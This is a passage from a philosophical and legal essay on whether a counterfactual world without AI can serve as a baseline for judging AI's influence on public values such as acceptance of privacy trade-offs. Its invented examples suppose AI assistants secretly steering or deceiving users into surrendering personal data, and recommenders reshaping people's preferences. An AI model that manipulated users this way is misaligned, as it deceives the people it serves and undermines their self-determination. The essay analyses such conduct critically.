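The but-for world in a damages case usually still contains the defendant, acting lawfully, but people can disagree about what the lawful conduct would have been. In one of Allen and colleagues' invented cases, a copier company has kept out a competitor by tying customers to unlawful long-term contracts. The competitor's expert assumes a world with no contracts, while the copier company's expert assumes legal medium-term contracts. Those would still have kept most of the customers from leaving, so the second expert's damages figure is much lower.

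Applied to AI, this approach would not normally use a world without AI as the reference point. Suppose the wrong in the privacy example is that assistants secretly steered users toward giving up their data. The lawful alternative is assistants that don't steer. If 55 percent of people would have accepted the trade with honest assistants, then steering accounts for 5 points of the observed 60 percent. Compared with the 52 percent in the world without public chatbots, the effect is 8 points, but 3 of those would have occurred with honest assistants too.

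The difference decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013). Cable television subscribers accused Comcast of raising prices around Philadelphia by buying competitors and swapping territory with them. They offered four explanations of how this raised prices. The trial court let them proceed as a group only on the explanation that Comcast had deterred "overbuilders", companies that build a second cable network where one already exists.

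The subscribers' expert compared the Philadelphia area with counties where Comcast had a smaller market share. He concluded that prices would have been 13.1 percent lower without the disputed conduct, a total difference of $875,576,662 for the group of more than 2 million people. But his but-for world removed all four alleged causes of high prices together. Five justices held that a model must measure only the damages from the theory still in the case, and they refused to let the group's claim go ahead on the basis of his model.

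The four dissenting justices pointed out that Comcast itself had argued that the other three causes had no effect on prices. If that was right, the whole overcharge must have come from overbuilders staying out of the market, and the model measured the correct overcharge. By this reasoning, a broad baseline can support a narrow claim if there is evidence that the other causes made no difference. For AI, such evidence is unlikely. A world without chatbots lacks hidden steering, but it also lacks accurate explanations, cheap advice and the new habits that come with them, and any of these could change what people think about privacy.

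### Certain harm and an uncertain amount

US courts deal with the uncertainty by requiring different levels of proof on different points. The rule is clearest in the Supreme Court's decision in *Story Parchment Company v. Paterson Parchment Paper Company* (1931). Three established parchment paper manufacturers had responded to a new competitor by jointly cutting prices, eventually below the cost of production. The new company sued for the income it would have earned at normal prices and for the lost value of its business. A jury awarded $65,000, which the trial court tripled, as the statute required. An appeals court threw out the award as speculative, partly because prices might have fallen even without the conspiracy.

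The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It conceded that the earlier, higher prices would not necessarily have continued. But it held that a plaintiff who has proved that the unlawful act did some harm may estimate the amount by reasonable inference from the evidence, even if the result is only approximate.

In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures, Inc.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court went further in explaining who should bear the uncertainty. Film distributors and theatre chains in Chicago had conspired to give their own theatres new films first. The owners of the independent Jackson Park Theatre had to wait ten weeks after a film finished its run in the city centre to show it. They offered two estimates of their loss between 1937 and 1942. The first compared their theatre with the Maryland Theatre, a competitor of similar size in a worse location, which had received films a week earlier and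 taken in $115,982 more. The second compared the Jackson Park's receipts with those of the preceding years, from which they had fallen by $125,659.

Neither comparison shows a free market, because the Maryland Theatre benefited from the conspiracy and the distribution system was already running before 1937. That year, Chicago theatres began showing two films at each performance, and those ahead of the Jackson Park in the queue then used up nearly every film, including ones they had previously passed over. An appeals court concluded that nobody could say what the Jackson Park would have earned without the conspiracy, and rejected the jury's award of $120,000.

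The Supreme Court restored the award. The conspirators themselves had prevented anyone from observing a free market, so they could not object that the estimate was imprecise. The Court reasoned that a stricter rule would encourage wrongdoers to make their wrong "so effective and complete" that nobody could measure the damage. A jury must still base its estimate on relevant data rather than guess.

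Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed that a wrongdoer should bear uncertainty about the amount of an injury, but he thought the theatre had not proved that it suffered any. Each distributor, acting alone and lawfully, might have favoured its own theatres anyway, and the Jackson Park might then have waited just as long for its films. His objection matters for AI because separating the fact of an injury from its amount is only useful if the fact can be established, and that also depends on a counterfactual.

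Given the invented spread for acceptance without chatbots, chatbots very likely contributed something to the observed 60 percent, though the amount could be anywhere from 2 to 15 points. A court that followed *Story Parchment* would not object to a range that wide. But real researchers have no such figures, and experiments that test people in a single sitting do not settle whether AI has changed a country's public values at all.

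European law leaves more of this to national courts. In 2013, the European Commission published a practical guide to estimating harm from breaches of competition law. According to JD Supra, the guide is not binding and national law sets the standard of proof, but that standard may not be less favourable than the one for similar domestic claims or make compensation practically impossible or excessively difficult to get. Covington's *The European Commission's guidance on passing on damages calculation* (2019) warns that national courts may choose different methods, which makes outcomes hard to predict. It also describes a second set of guidelines, which covers overcharges that a buyer passes on to its own customers. If a shop pays $2 too much for each unit and raises its own price by $1.50, the shop loses 50 cents a unit and its customers lose $1.50.

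### How far the method carries over to values

These cases remove an agreement or a contract but leave the technology in place. Fogel's America without railroads is a closer precedent because he removed a whole technology. But he was studying economic growth, and economists can put a price on moving wheat by canal instead of by rail. Even so, his estimate faced Elster's dilemma.

Damages cases also tend to cover a short period. The Jackson Park's claim covered five years. Over a longer period, more unrelated events can affect the outcome. Allen and colleagues give the example of a painter who used faulty paint and argued that a hurricane three months later would have ruined a good paint job anyway. Small errors in an assumed trend also accumulate. If a researcher is wrong by half a percentage point a year about how opinion on privacy would have moved without chatbots, the error after 14 years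 is 7 points, nearly as large as the 8-point effect the researcher is trying to measure.

The experts in a price-fixing case can usually study only one market. A theft of a few goods doesn't change the price of all such goods, so a damages study can treat the rest of the economy as fixed. When the effects are wider, the study must cover them. Allen and colleagues describe a supplier of printer ink that sues a printer manufacturer for unlawfully keeping it out of the market. The supplier assumes it would have been the only new seller, but the manufacturer replies that others would also have entered and pushed prices down. An estimate of public values without chatbots has to account for schools, workplaces, news and friendships at once, and in each of them something else would have taken the chatbots' place.

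Comparing the but-for world with the actual one is simpler when the outcome is measured in money. A dollar is the same unit in both worlds, and a buyer who pays more for the same thing is worse off. Survey answers are harder to interpret because a question may change its meaning between the two worlds, and a rise in acceptance is not necessarily a harm.

Untouched comparison markets are also scarce once most people use AI or live among people who do, but they are easier to find early on. Suppose a company adds AI writing suggestions to its email service in one region in January and in a similar region a year later. Over that year, acceptance of the privacy trade rises from 41 to 45 percent in the first region and from 39 to 40 percent in the second. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect is 3 percentage points. Researchers could check the parallel-trends assumption against earlier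 surveys and ask how many people in the second region had already used similar tools. The method is reasonably reliable here because the question concerns one feature over one year and the comparison region was largely unexposed. It does not estimate what the country would have valued after 14 years without any chatbots.

Finally, in court each side hires an expert who looks for mistakes in the other's work, and under US federal rules a judge can exclude testimony that rests on insufficient data or unreliable methods. There is no such forum for disputes about public values. The companies with the best data have an interest in the result, a well-known problem in carbon markets, and members of the public have neither the data nor a reason to pay for an expert. A regulator could commission rival teams and give them the same records. That would expose weak assumptions, but it couldn't supply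 missing comparison groups. A language model's guess at what people without AI would say couldn't supply them either, unless someone had a way to test the guess.

How good an estimate has to be depends on the decision it supports. A regulator might plan to act if chatbots have raised acceptance by more than 5 points, which means that acceptance without them would have been below 55 percent. The invented spread gives that a probability of 70 percent. This is enough for a regulator who applies the standard of "more likely than not", which civil courts usually require, but not for one who wants to be 90 percent sure. Neither regulator needs an exact baseline. This is the most convincing case for the practical view, but it still depends on someone having a defensible way to arrive at the 70 percent.

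### Who should bear the uncertainty about AI

The reasoning in *Bigelow* seems to fit AI well. If a company's assistant reaches nearly everyone, researchers have nobody to compare its users with. If that uncertainty counts in the company's favour, the wider its influence, the safer it is from a finding that it had any. Counting the uncertainty against the company would remove that advantage. Given an estimate of 2 to 15 points, a regulator would assume a figure nearer 15 until the company showed otherwise.

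But the conspirators in *Bigelow* had already broken the law when they were made to bear the uncertainty. As Covington notes, European claimants generally have little difficulty proving an infringement once a competition authority has found one. Offering a chatbot to the public is not in itself an infringement, nor is a change in public values necessarily an injury. If the estimated effect ranges from −3 to 10 points, then under a rule that assumes the worst, the company would be held responsible for weakening people's attachment to privacy even though it may have strengthened it.

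Competition law also excludes some real losses. A company may lose business because two of its competitors merge and become more efficient, but it can't claim damages, because the loss comes from increased competition, which the law exists to protect. An equivalent rule for values would have to distinguish people who changed their minds because an assistant gave them accurate information from people whom it manipulated. Uncertainty about the size of each group could reasonably count against a company that had manipulated users, but it is hard to see why it should count against one that hadn't.

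One might instead presume harm without requiring proof in each case. In 2013, the European Commission proposed a directive under which courts would presume that a cartel had caused harm unless the companies proved otherwise. Oxera's *The EU draft Damages Actions Directive* (2013) notes that the Commission cited economic evidence for the presumption, but objects that "cartel" has no clear legal definition. But the presumption applies only to companies that have broken competition law, and it draws on evidence from past cartels. There is no comparable record of societies whose values AI has changed for the worse.

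A legislature could make the shift in burden easier to defend by creating a narrower duty. It could require large AI companies to introduce major features region by region, keep records of what their systems recommended, and give independent researchers access to both. A company that failed to do so would have broken a rule, and its failure would be the reason nobody could measure its influence. The principle in *Bigelow* would then apply to it directly, even if nobody had yet decided whether the influence was good or bad. A company that complied would bear no such burden, even if the evidence still left its effect on public values uncertain.

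## The view that an unknowable world can still guide judgement

The no-AI baseline might guide judgement even if nobody can know what public values would have been without AI. The possibility that they would have been different can still affect what we investigate and which arguments we accept. Estimating damages requires a figure, but some ideas guide people without one, as the ideal of impartiality does when it helps us notice that a judge favours a friend.

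Philosophers call such an idea a regulative ideal, which guides inquiry or conduct even though nobody can fully reach or know it. The notion goes back to Immanuel Kant.

### Kant's pure water

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant separates two uses of ideas that go beyond all possible experience. We use an idea constitutively when we take it to describe a real object, and regulatively when we use it to direct our inquiries. For example, imagination, memory and wit look like separate powers of the mind, but psychologists who use the idea of a single fundamental power look for what the three have in common. Kant claims only that we should look for this power, not that it exists. He compares such an idea to the point behind a mirror from which reflected objects seem to come. Nothing is at that point, but the reflection lets us see what is behind us.

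His example closest to the no-AI baseline comes from the chemistry of his day. Nobody finds pure earth, pure water or pure air, he writes, but chemists need these concepts to work out how much each contributes to what they observe. Asking how much of the 20-point rise in acceptance of the privacy trade came from AI also means dividing an effect among causes that occur together.

Kant also discusses ideal individuals, such as the wise man of the Stoics. This man exists only in thought, yet people can compare themselves with him and see how far they fall short. Kant warns against portraying him in a novel, because any believable character would have human limits and readers might start to think that wisdom was a fiction. A detailed portrait of 2036 without chatbots carries a similar risk, since readers who notice one implausible detail may dismiss the whole question of AI's influence.

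A society without AI is only partly like one of Kant's ideals. Kant thinks reason determines the content of an ideal by rules, and he contrasts ideals with products of the imagination, which he likens to blurred sketches drawn from various experiences. A society without AI is more like one of those sketches, since no rule of reason determines what its members think about privacy. It also isn't a model of perfection, because its members might be cruel or badly informed. Pure water is therefore a better model for the baseline than the wise man. Chemists use the concept of pure water to separate causes, without having to think it morally better than river water.

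Scholars also disagree about what a regulative idea presupposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics*, Kant sometimes recommends looking for unity in nature merely for our convenience, and sometimes insists that we must assume nature really has it. Kraus, in *Kant's Ideas of Reason*, describes a related division between readers who think Kant's ideas refer to real things and those who think they are useful fictions. Hájek's argument would be a problem for the baseline if inquiry had to assume a definite object, but researchers can try to narrow a range of probable figures without assuming that one of them is correct.

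### Rousseau's state of nature

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) in response to a question from the Academy of Dijon about where inequality comes from and whether natural law authorises it. He thought he could answer only by working out what people were like before society changed them. In the preface, he admits that this natural condition may never have existed and probably never will, but insists that we still need accurate notions of it to judge our present condition.

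Rousseau compares the human soul to a statue of the sea god Glaucus, which time and storms have disfigured until it looks like a wild animal. He argues that each advance in knowledge changes people further, which makes their original state harder to understand. A society that waits until 2036 to study AI's influence could have a similar problem, because by then AI may have changed both the people in the study and the researchers.

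Rousseau asks what experiments would reveal natural man, and how anyone could carry them out within society. He doubts that philosophers and rulers would cooperate for long enough. Experiments on AI, such as staggered releases, are easier to arrange, but they also need powerful organisations to cooperate.

Rousseau has no experiments to draw on, so he reasons hypothetically. He sets historical facts aside and compares his method to how physicists reason about the formation of the earth. He then subtracts from human beings everything they could have acquired only through long progress. This leaves a concern for one's own well-being and a reluctance to see others suffer, two principles that he thinks come before reason.

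Imagining a world without AI, or without society, can expose mistakes even if we are uncertain what that world would be like. Rousseau complains that earlier philosophers gave natural man a right to keep what belongs to him without explaining what "belong" could have meant before society existed. We can see that problem without knowing what the state of nature was like.

### Mill's negative lesson

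In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the philosopher John Stuart Mill also considers a condition that nobody has observed, but he does not try to describe it. Defenders of women's subordination said it suited women's nature. Mill replies that nobody can know the nature of either sex while people have seen the two only in their existing relation. Upbringing represses some of women's abilities and forces the growth of others. He compares this to keeping half a tree in a steam bath and the other half in snow, then believing that the tree grew that way by itself.

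Mill argues that to establish a natural difference between men and women, one would have to subtract everything that education and circumstances could explain and see whether anything remained. He thinks that nobody understands the formation of character well enough to do this, but that the question of women's rights does not depend on it. If women cannot do a job, a law against their doing it is unnecessary, and if they can do it less well than men, competition will favour the men. He therefore favours removing the restrictions and seeing what women do. His broader lesson is that we should distrust claims about what is natural and widen freedom.

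Mill's opponents could also point out that many women accepted their position. He answers that many did not, and that men had used the whole force of education to produce the acceptance. If an arrangement produces its own support, that support is poor evidence in its favour. Still, he agrees to let custom and general feeling count against him unless he can show that something other than their soundness produced them.

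In the case of AI, Mill's distrust applies equally to a company that claims the public would have come to accept the privacy trade anyway and to a critic who claims the public would have rejected it. His remedy is harder to apply. Opening the professions to women removed a cause of the distortion, but giving everyone a free choice about AI leaves AI in place, where it may influence the choice. Free choice also did little for the students who stayed on TikTok although they would have preferred that nobody had it. A better equivalent might be to keep some schools, newspapers and clinics running without AI, so that people can compare them with those that use it.

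### What the ideal could do

Suppose that in 2036 a government wants to let AI companies collect personal data by default, on the grounds that 60 percent of adults accept the privacy trade. Nobody knows what that figure would have been without AI, but the idea of a baseline could still be useful in four ways.

The baseline could keep the question of AI's influence open. A minister who has only the survey may treat the 60 percent as a plain fact about the public. Someone who also considers the baseline will ask how people came to hold that opinion, and won't assume that AI had no influence just because there is no evidence that it did.

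The counterfactual society could also place a burden of proof on anyone who cites current values as independent support for AI. Suppose a company cites majority approval of its AI assistants as evidence that they are good for people. If good assistants have a 90 percent chance of winning majority approval and bad ones have a 30 percent chance, approval triples the odds that the assistants are good. But if persuasive assistants have a 90 percent chance of winning approval whether they are good or bad, approval leaves those odds unchanged. The company would then need other evidence, such as whether users are healthier or better informed. Mill's concession suggests that critics should first show that AI could plausibly have influenced the opinion. The experiments with biased writing suggestions partly show this, but only for single sittings. Shifting the burden also has milder consequences here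 than in court cases over damages, because a company that fails to meet it loses the argument but pays nothing.

Third, the counterfactual gives researchers a reason to preserve records and comparison groups. Nobody in 2036 can survey the public of 2022. Survey archives with the exact question wording, recorded interviews and regions that receive an AI product late are therefore valuable, even if researchers will never reconstruct the whole baseline from them.

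Finally, the ideal could determine the direction of a correction even when its size is unknown. Suppose AI raised acceptance by *e* points. Using the observed 60 percent as the baseline then gives an error of *e* points. Subtracting *c* points leaves an error of |*e* − *c*|, which is smaller than *e* whenever *c* is more than zero and less than 2*e*. If the effect is between 2 and 15 points, any correction smaller than 4 points is an improvement. A correction of 10 points could be a mistake, because if the true effect is 2 points, the error rises from 2 to 8. Knowing the direction is therefore not enough to justify any particular correction. We also need evidence of the effect's minimum size.

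### The theory of second best

A step that makes society more like one without AI may not bring people's values closer to what they would have been. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general reason to doubt that each such step would help in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting all the others is not necessarily the best it can do, and meeting one more may make things worse.

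Suppose a company has a monopoly and pollutes a river. An ideal economy would have neither the monopoly nor the pollution. But a monopolist produces less to keep its price high, so it also pollutes less. If the government breaks up the company and does nothing about pollution, it ends the monopoly but makes the pollution worse.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended a version of the view that a government unable to calculate the best available policy should still meet whichever ideal conditions it can. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, objects that the effect of any one change depends on the context. *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (2023), published on the Blog of the APA, raises similar doubts about the ethical argument that an unjust society should ignore race in university admissions because a perfectly just one would.

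An invented breakdown of the privacy example shows how this could go wrong with AI. Suppose acceptance would have been 52 percent without AI, and AI affects it in three ways. Foreign assistants steer users towards giving up their data, which adds 12 points. AI privacy tools that warn people about risks subtract 7, and AI news summaries add 3. The total is the observed 60 percent. The government cannot control the foreign assistants, but it can ban or promote the other two.

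| Policy | Steering | Warnings | Summaries | AI influences removed | Acceptance | Distance from 52% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | +12 | −7 | +3 | 0 of 3 | 60% | 8 points |
| Ban summaries | +12 | −7 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 57% | 5 points |
| Ban warnings | +12 | 0 | +3 | 1 of 3 | 67% | 15 points |
| Ban both | +12 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 64% | 12 points |
| Double the warnings | +12 | −14 | +3 | 0 of 3 | 53% | 1 point |

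Banning both matches the world without AI on two of three features, but it leaves acceptance further from that baseline than doing nothing does, and the policy that comes closest adds more AI.

Partial knowledge can mislead researchers in the same way. *The Epistemology of Second Best*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that more knowledge does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Suppose researchers measure the effect of the warnings accurately but know nothing about the other two influences. They will conclude that AI lowered acceptance by 7 points and put the baseline at 67 percent, which is 15 points too high. Without any correction, they would have been only 8 points off. If the evidence covers only some of AI's effects, a correction may even go in the wrong direction. This is a reason to value comparison groups that go without AI entirely, as well as studies of single features.

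The theory does not refute every use of an ideal. Daoust (2024), who applies it to norms for forming beliefs, stresses the difference between its mathematical model and the conclusions people draw from it. A critic who uses the theory has to show that the model fits the case. If all three influences in the example had raised acceptance, removing any one would have brought acceptance closer to 52 percent.

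In *Assessing ideal theories*, Wiens (2016) goes further and argues that the theory gives no compelling general reason against aiming at an ideal. But he adds that people who recommend an ideal as a target must study causes and compare alternatives, which ideal theorists usually don't do. This requirement weakens the argument's support for the no-AI baseline, because in the example that work would include estimating the 12, −7 and 3 points. Anyone with all three estimates could subtract them from 60 to calculate the baseline, so it would no longer be unknowable.

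Moving from policies to principles does not avoid the difficulty. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) shows how the theorem can extend to the choice of principles themselves, although many philosophers thought that second-best problems arise only when principles are put into practice. For example, "AI should not influence people's values" may be a good principle in a society where nobody manipulates anyone, but a bad one where foreign assistants are steering people and AI warnings are the best defence.

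The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a way to defend using closeness to an ideal as a guide. If we describe societies only by features that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better, then the best achievable society is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. Honesty might be such a feature, as might people's ability to think for themselves, but the absence of news summaries is not. Once we have a list of these features, however, we can aim for them directly and have little need for a society without AI as a target.

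### Comparing options without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), argues that we can choose between real policies without a picture of perfect justice. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) calls this the Redundancy Claim. Sen also holds that identifying a fully just society would not be enough for a reasoned choice. A review in La Vie des idées recounts his analogy that we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest.

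Kamm's *Sen on Justice and Rights* describes a similar analogy, in which we can judge a particular Picasso against a particular Van Gogh without knowing what a perfect picture would look like. Sen also accepts that some pairs of options may have no clear ranking, and recommends removing the injustices we can recognise. One could likewise require AI assistants to disclose who pays for their recommendations, because disclosure is better than secret steering whatever people would have valued without AI.

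This objection is strong against using the baseline to choose policies, but weaker against using it to measure influence. The no-AI baseline is more like sea level than like Everest. We need sea level to say how high a mountain is, but not to say how much higher it is than another. If honest assistants would lower acceptance from 60 to 55 percent, the difference is 5 points whether the no-AI figure is 45 or 52, and we need that figure only to measure AI's total effect.

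The baseline also matters to someone who wants public values to stay close to it. If one policy would lead to 50 percent acceptance and another to 57 percent, the first is closer when the baseline is below 53.5 percent and the second is closer when it is above. But this person first has to explain why closeness is desirable, and Sen's argument challenges that assumption.

A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the options is acceptable. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, grants that an ordering from less just to more just is enough for choosing among the available options, but asks whether it also matters if anything is just or unjust. A regulator who knows only that one assistant is less manipulative than another might approve it even though both are unacceptable. A no-AI baseline would not settle whether either is acceptable, since a departure from the baseline can be harmless.

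### An ideal that anyone can fill in

If nobody can check what a society without AI would value, speakers can attribute their own opinions to it. Rousseau saw the same danger in theories of natural law. He says writers worked out which rules would be useful for people to agree on, then called those rules natural. He also accused other philosophers of describing people in society while claiming to describe people in nature.

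Rousseau's own account is open to the same charge. His natural man sleeps lightly, eats under an oak tree, rarely falls ill and needs no doctors, a picture that suits a critic of civilised life. Thomas Hobbes had described natural man as eager to fight, and Samuel Pufendorf as timid. In the case of AI, an advocate for privacy could imagine a public that would have guarded its data, while a technology company could imagine one that would have welcomed convenience even sooner.

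One reply is not to picture the ideal at all, as Kant recommends for the wise man. According to a review of *Re-Presenting the Good Society* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Maeve Cooke thinks instead that ideals need some content to motivate people, but that any picture of the good society must remain open to challenge. Her approach makes sense for an ideal meant to inspire reform. The no-AI baseline has a narrower purpose, and a vivid picture of it would mostly give people something to argue for.

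The philosopher Dorothy Emmet defends ideals of this kind in *The Role of the Unrealisable*. In her chapter on Kant, *Regulative Ideals*, Emmet (1994) sets aside whether his ideas refer to anything real and examines how people use them in practical reasoning. She argues more broadly that ideals nobody can realise still influence what people do and inform their criticism of what they reject. She warns against believing that such an ideal is within reach and against becoming cynical on discovering that it isn't. With AI, the first mistake would be to announce that 52 percent is what the public would really have thought without it. The second would be to conclude that, because nobody can defend a figure, AI's influence on values doesn't matter.

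Emmet answers the charge that the ideal is useless, but people can still read their own views into it. To guard against this, one can check whether an argument would still work if an opponent described the society without AI. The case for keeping survey records is equally good whether acceptance there would have been 70 percent or 45 percent, but the case for overruling a public vote depends on the figure.

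| Use of the baseline | Does it work whatever the baseline is? | What else it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the question of influence open | Yes | A plausible way for AI to affect the values in question |
| Questioning current values as independent support for AI | Yes | Evidence that AI could have helped to produce them |
| Preserving records and comparison groups | Yes | Action before nearly everyone is exposed |
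| Correcting a survey figure up or down | No | Evidence of the overall direction and a minimum size |
| Overruling the public in the name of what it would have wanted | No | An estimate, and a reason to give those values authority |
| Making society more like one without AI | No | Knowledge of how AI's effects combine, and a reason to want the resemblance |

Critics of AI who discount the public's approval of it as a product of AI would have to examine the public's disapproval in the same way. If 60 percent of the public came to oppose AI assistants, AI might have partly caused that opposition too, for example because chatbots had repeated warnings about themselves or because their spread had provoked a backlash.

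## The view that value change should be judged without a counterfactual

The no-AI baseline compares what people value with what they would have valued in a society without AI. We could instead examine how their values changed, or whether they can endorse the change. If an assistant lied to its users about what companies do with their data, we can object to the lie without working out what the users would have thought if there had been no assistant.

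### Self-determined change

Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that people's values are malleable, and later in the same series of essays she asks which changes in values are legitimate. To answer this, she looks at how a change came about rather than whether the new values are good, because a person whose values change also acquires a new standard for judging the change. The old self and the new self may therefore disagree about the result.

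Ammann describes three characters who come to love jazz. One, Daniel, falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates the music. Another, Elsa, joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Most people would object only to Elsa's change, although she and Daniel end up with the same taste. Ammann thinks the difference lies mainly in how much a person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

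In Finley's case, a recommender system shows Finley many videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the company wanted to make money, perhaps by encouraging compulsive viewing. But Finley could stop far more easily than Elsa. Ammann concludes that this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Much of AI's influence probably resembles Finley's case, so her account often won't settle whether AI has changed someone's values legitimately.

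Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, where adults shape children's values before the children can direct much for themselves. She accepts that her standard would rule out some welcome changes, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a button. One reader objected that people can reasonably accept a change they can't interrupt, just as they can reasonably cross a hanging bridge where stopping halfway may be dangerous.

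Despite these gaps, researchers can use the account to judge value change without a baseline. Suppose they interview the same 100 adults in 2022 and 2036, and the number who accept the privacy trade rises from 40 to 60 because 25 people come to accept it and 5 stop. Of the 25, 15 changed their minds after reading about data protection law. AI assistants steered the other 10 by hiding what companies did with their data. Those 10 changes are objectionable whether 40, 52 or 60 of the adults would have accepted the trade without AI.

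### Endorsing the process

The philosopher John Christman proposed a historical test of autonomy, based on whether a person would, on reflection, reject the process that gave them a value. Daniel would presumably accept how he came to love jazz. Elsa might also accept how she came to hold her values if the cult has indoctrinated her thoroughly, so the test has to exclude reflection distorted by the same pressures.

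People can also keep an opinion without accepting how they came to hold it. In the experiment with biased writing suggestions, telling people about the bias afterwards did not undo the shift in their opinions. Some of them might still have resented how the shift came about, and Christman's test depends on whether they did.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn similar ideas into limits on what an AI system may do. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

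- **Coherence.** The layers should not conflict too much over time. A parent who works longer hours to support a family may end up neglecting it.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, the person should not strongly prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.
- **Sound information.** The factual beliefs behind the person's preferences should not become less accurate. This condition does not apply to moral disagreements.
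- **Bounded influence.** The system should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would have been under some reference policy.
- **Empowerment.** The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Endorsement is a weak safeguard by itself, because the person gives it after their preferences have changed. Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, would endorse his conversion. The requirement of sound information would protect him if the conspiracy theories were false, but it would not rule out a change in taste, such as coming to like jazz, which involves no factual error. If a system used the cult's methods on Elsa and left her contented, it would mainly fail the requirements of bounded influence and empowerment.

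### Waldron's case against but-for standards

The strongest general argument against but-for standards comes from a dispute about stolen land and unpaid labour. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed correcting past injustice by estimating what people would own had it never happened, then redistributing property to match. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised this idea in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992).

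Pomona College's *Who Owes What?* (2021) explains part of the criticism with the example of slavery. If enslaved workers had received wages, what their descendants would own today depends on decisions that nobody made. At 5 percent interest, an unpaid $1,000 would have grown to about $131,500 after a century, but a grandchild might have gambled it all away. Assuming that everyone would have chosen sensibly doesn't solve the problem, because on Nozick's own theory, property passes justly from one person to another only through choices they really make. For example, I don't owe a singer money just because I would have paid her had I known how good she was.

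The same applies to values. The 52 percent who would have accepted the privacy trade without chatbots would have done so after hearing arguments and making up their minds. That deliberation never happened, so even a perfect forecast would describe conclusions nobody had reached. Similarly, when fraud has decided an election, the usual remedy is to hold another one rather than count the votes people would have cast.

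Some guesses about what people would have chosen are safe. For example, we can be confident that peoples who lost their territory to force and deception would not have freely given up the land they needed to survive, because we know what they had chosen before. This answers the complaint that such claims are always uncertain, but it does not give the guessed choices any authority. Waldron's argument also does not affect the use of a baseline for measurement.

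Waldron also asks why we should undo only one injustice, and why we should settle for what would have happened instead of aiming for something better. A society without AI would still have dishonest advertising and partisan newspapers, so its values would need a defence too.

Waldron's other main argument is that changed circumstances can alter what justice requires. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. Out of greed, one group forces another to share its waterhole. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole nearby. The intruders now have a right to share the water, because they would die without it. Their original act was unjust and may still call for compensation, but Waldron says that later events have superseded the injustice, so their continued use of the waterhole is no longer unjust.

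He had New Zealand in mind, where the British Crown acquired 34 million acres from the Ngāi Tahu, a Māori tribe, for just over £14,750. He accepts that this was unjust and that apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due. But the population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, and technology has transformed what the land can produce, so he doubts that justice still requires the same distribution of land as it did then.

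Similarly, a value that people acquired unjustly can later become justified. Suppose AI assistants deceive people in 2028 into letting clinics pool their medical records. In 2034, a new disease spreads and doctors need the pooled records to trace it. People now have a good reason to accept pooling, whatever first persuaded them. A government that tried to restore the attitudes of a society without AI would be asking them to ignore that reason.

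More troublingly, the wrongdoer may have helped create the new circumstances. In another version of Waldron's story, the intruders could have reached a different waterhole if they had stayed at home, but now their infant children are too far away to survive the walk. Waldron thinks the children's need still counts. By the same reasoning, if clinics have dismantled every other way of tracing disease because the public accepted pooling, the public has a reason to keep accepting it. A company could exploit this by making people dependent on its product before anyone objected.

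Supersession justifies less than this suggests. Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes Waldron's warning that supersession does not always happen, because it depends on which circumstances matter morally and how they have changed. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* adds that new circumstances may cancel a claim to get something back without cancelling a claim to reparation. The company that deceived its users could therefore owe them reparation even if nobody should try to reverse their change of mind.

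The Cree legal scholar Sanderson shows in *Redressing the Right Wrong* that one can keep a but-for standard without guessing at individual choices. He wants to put Indigenous people in Canada in the position they would have been in without the injustice. He thinks the greatest wrong against them, greater than the theft of land, was the suppression of institutions that affirmed their values. Canadian law banned ceremonies such as the potlatch, and for over a century the authorities took nearly every Indigenous child away to distant schools. His remedy is to help communities build and maintain modern institutions of their own. We can know that people would have had such institutions without knowing what each of them would have come to value.

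This may be the best use of a but-for standard for AI as well. If chatbots have driven out local newspapers or classroom debates, a government could restore them and let people reach their own conclusions. It would still need evidence that AI caused the loss, but not an estimate of how widely a value would be accepted in a society without AI.

### Whether the counterfactual has gone

Elsa's case suggests that we can judge whether a change in someone's values was self-determined without knowing what they would have come to value without the pressure. Suppose she had already bought tickets for a year of concerts and would have learned to love jazz even without the cult. The cult would then have made no difference to her eventual taste, but what it did to her would have been just as wrong.

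This view still relies on other counterfactuals. The claim that Finley could stop watching is about what would happen if Finley tried, and Christman's test concerns what a person would think after reflection. But researchers can create these conditions. They can ask users to switch off a feed for a week and see how many manage it, or show them how the feed chose its videos and ask whether they object.

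Kanwal and Tran's bounded-influence condition is openly counterfactual. Let π be the system's policy, π₀ the reference policy and θₜ the person's preferences at step *t*. The gap between the two policies is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

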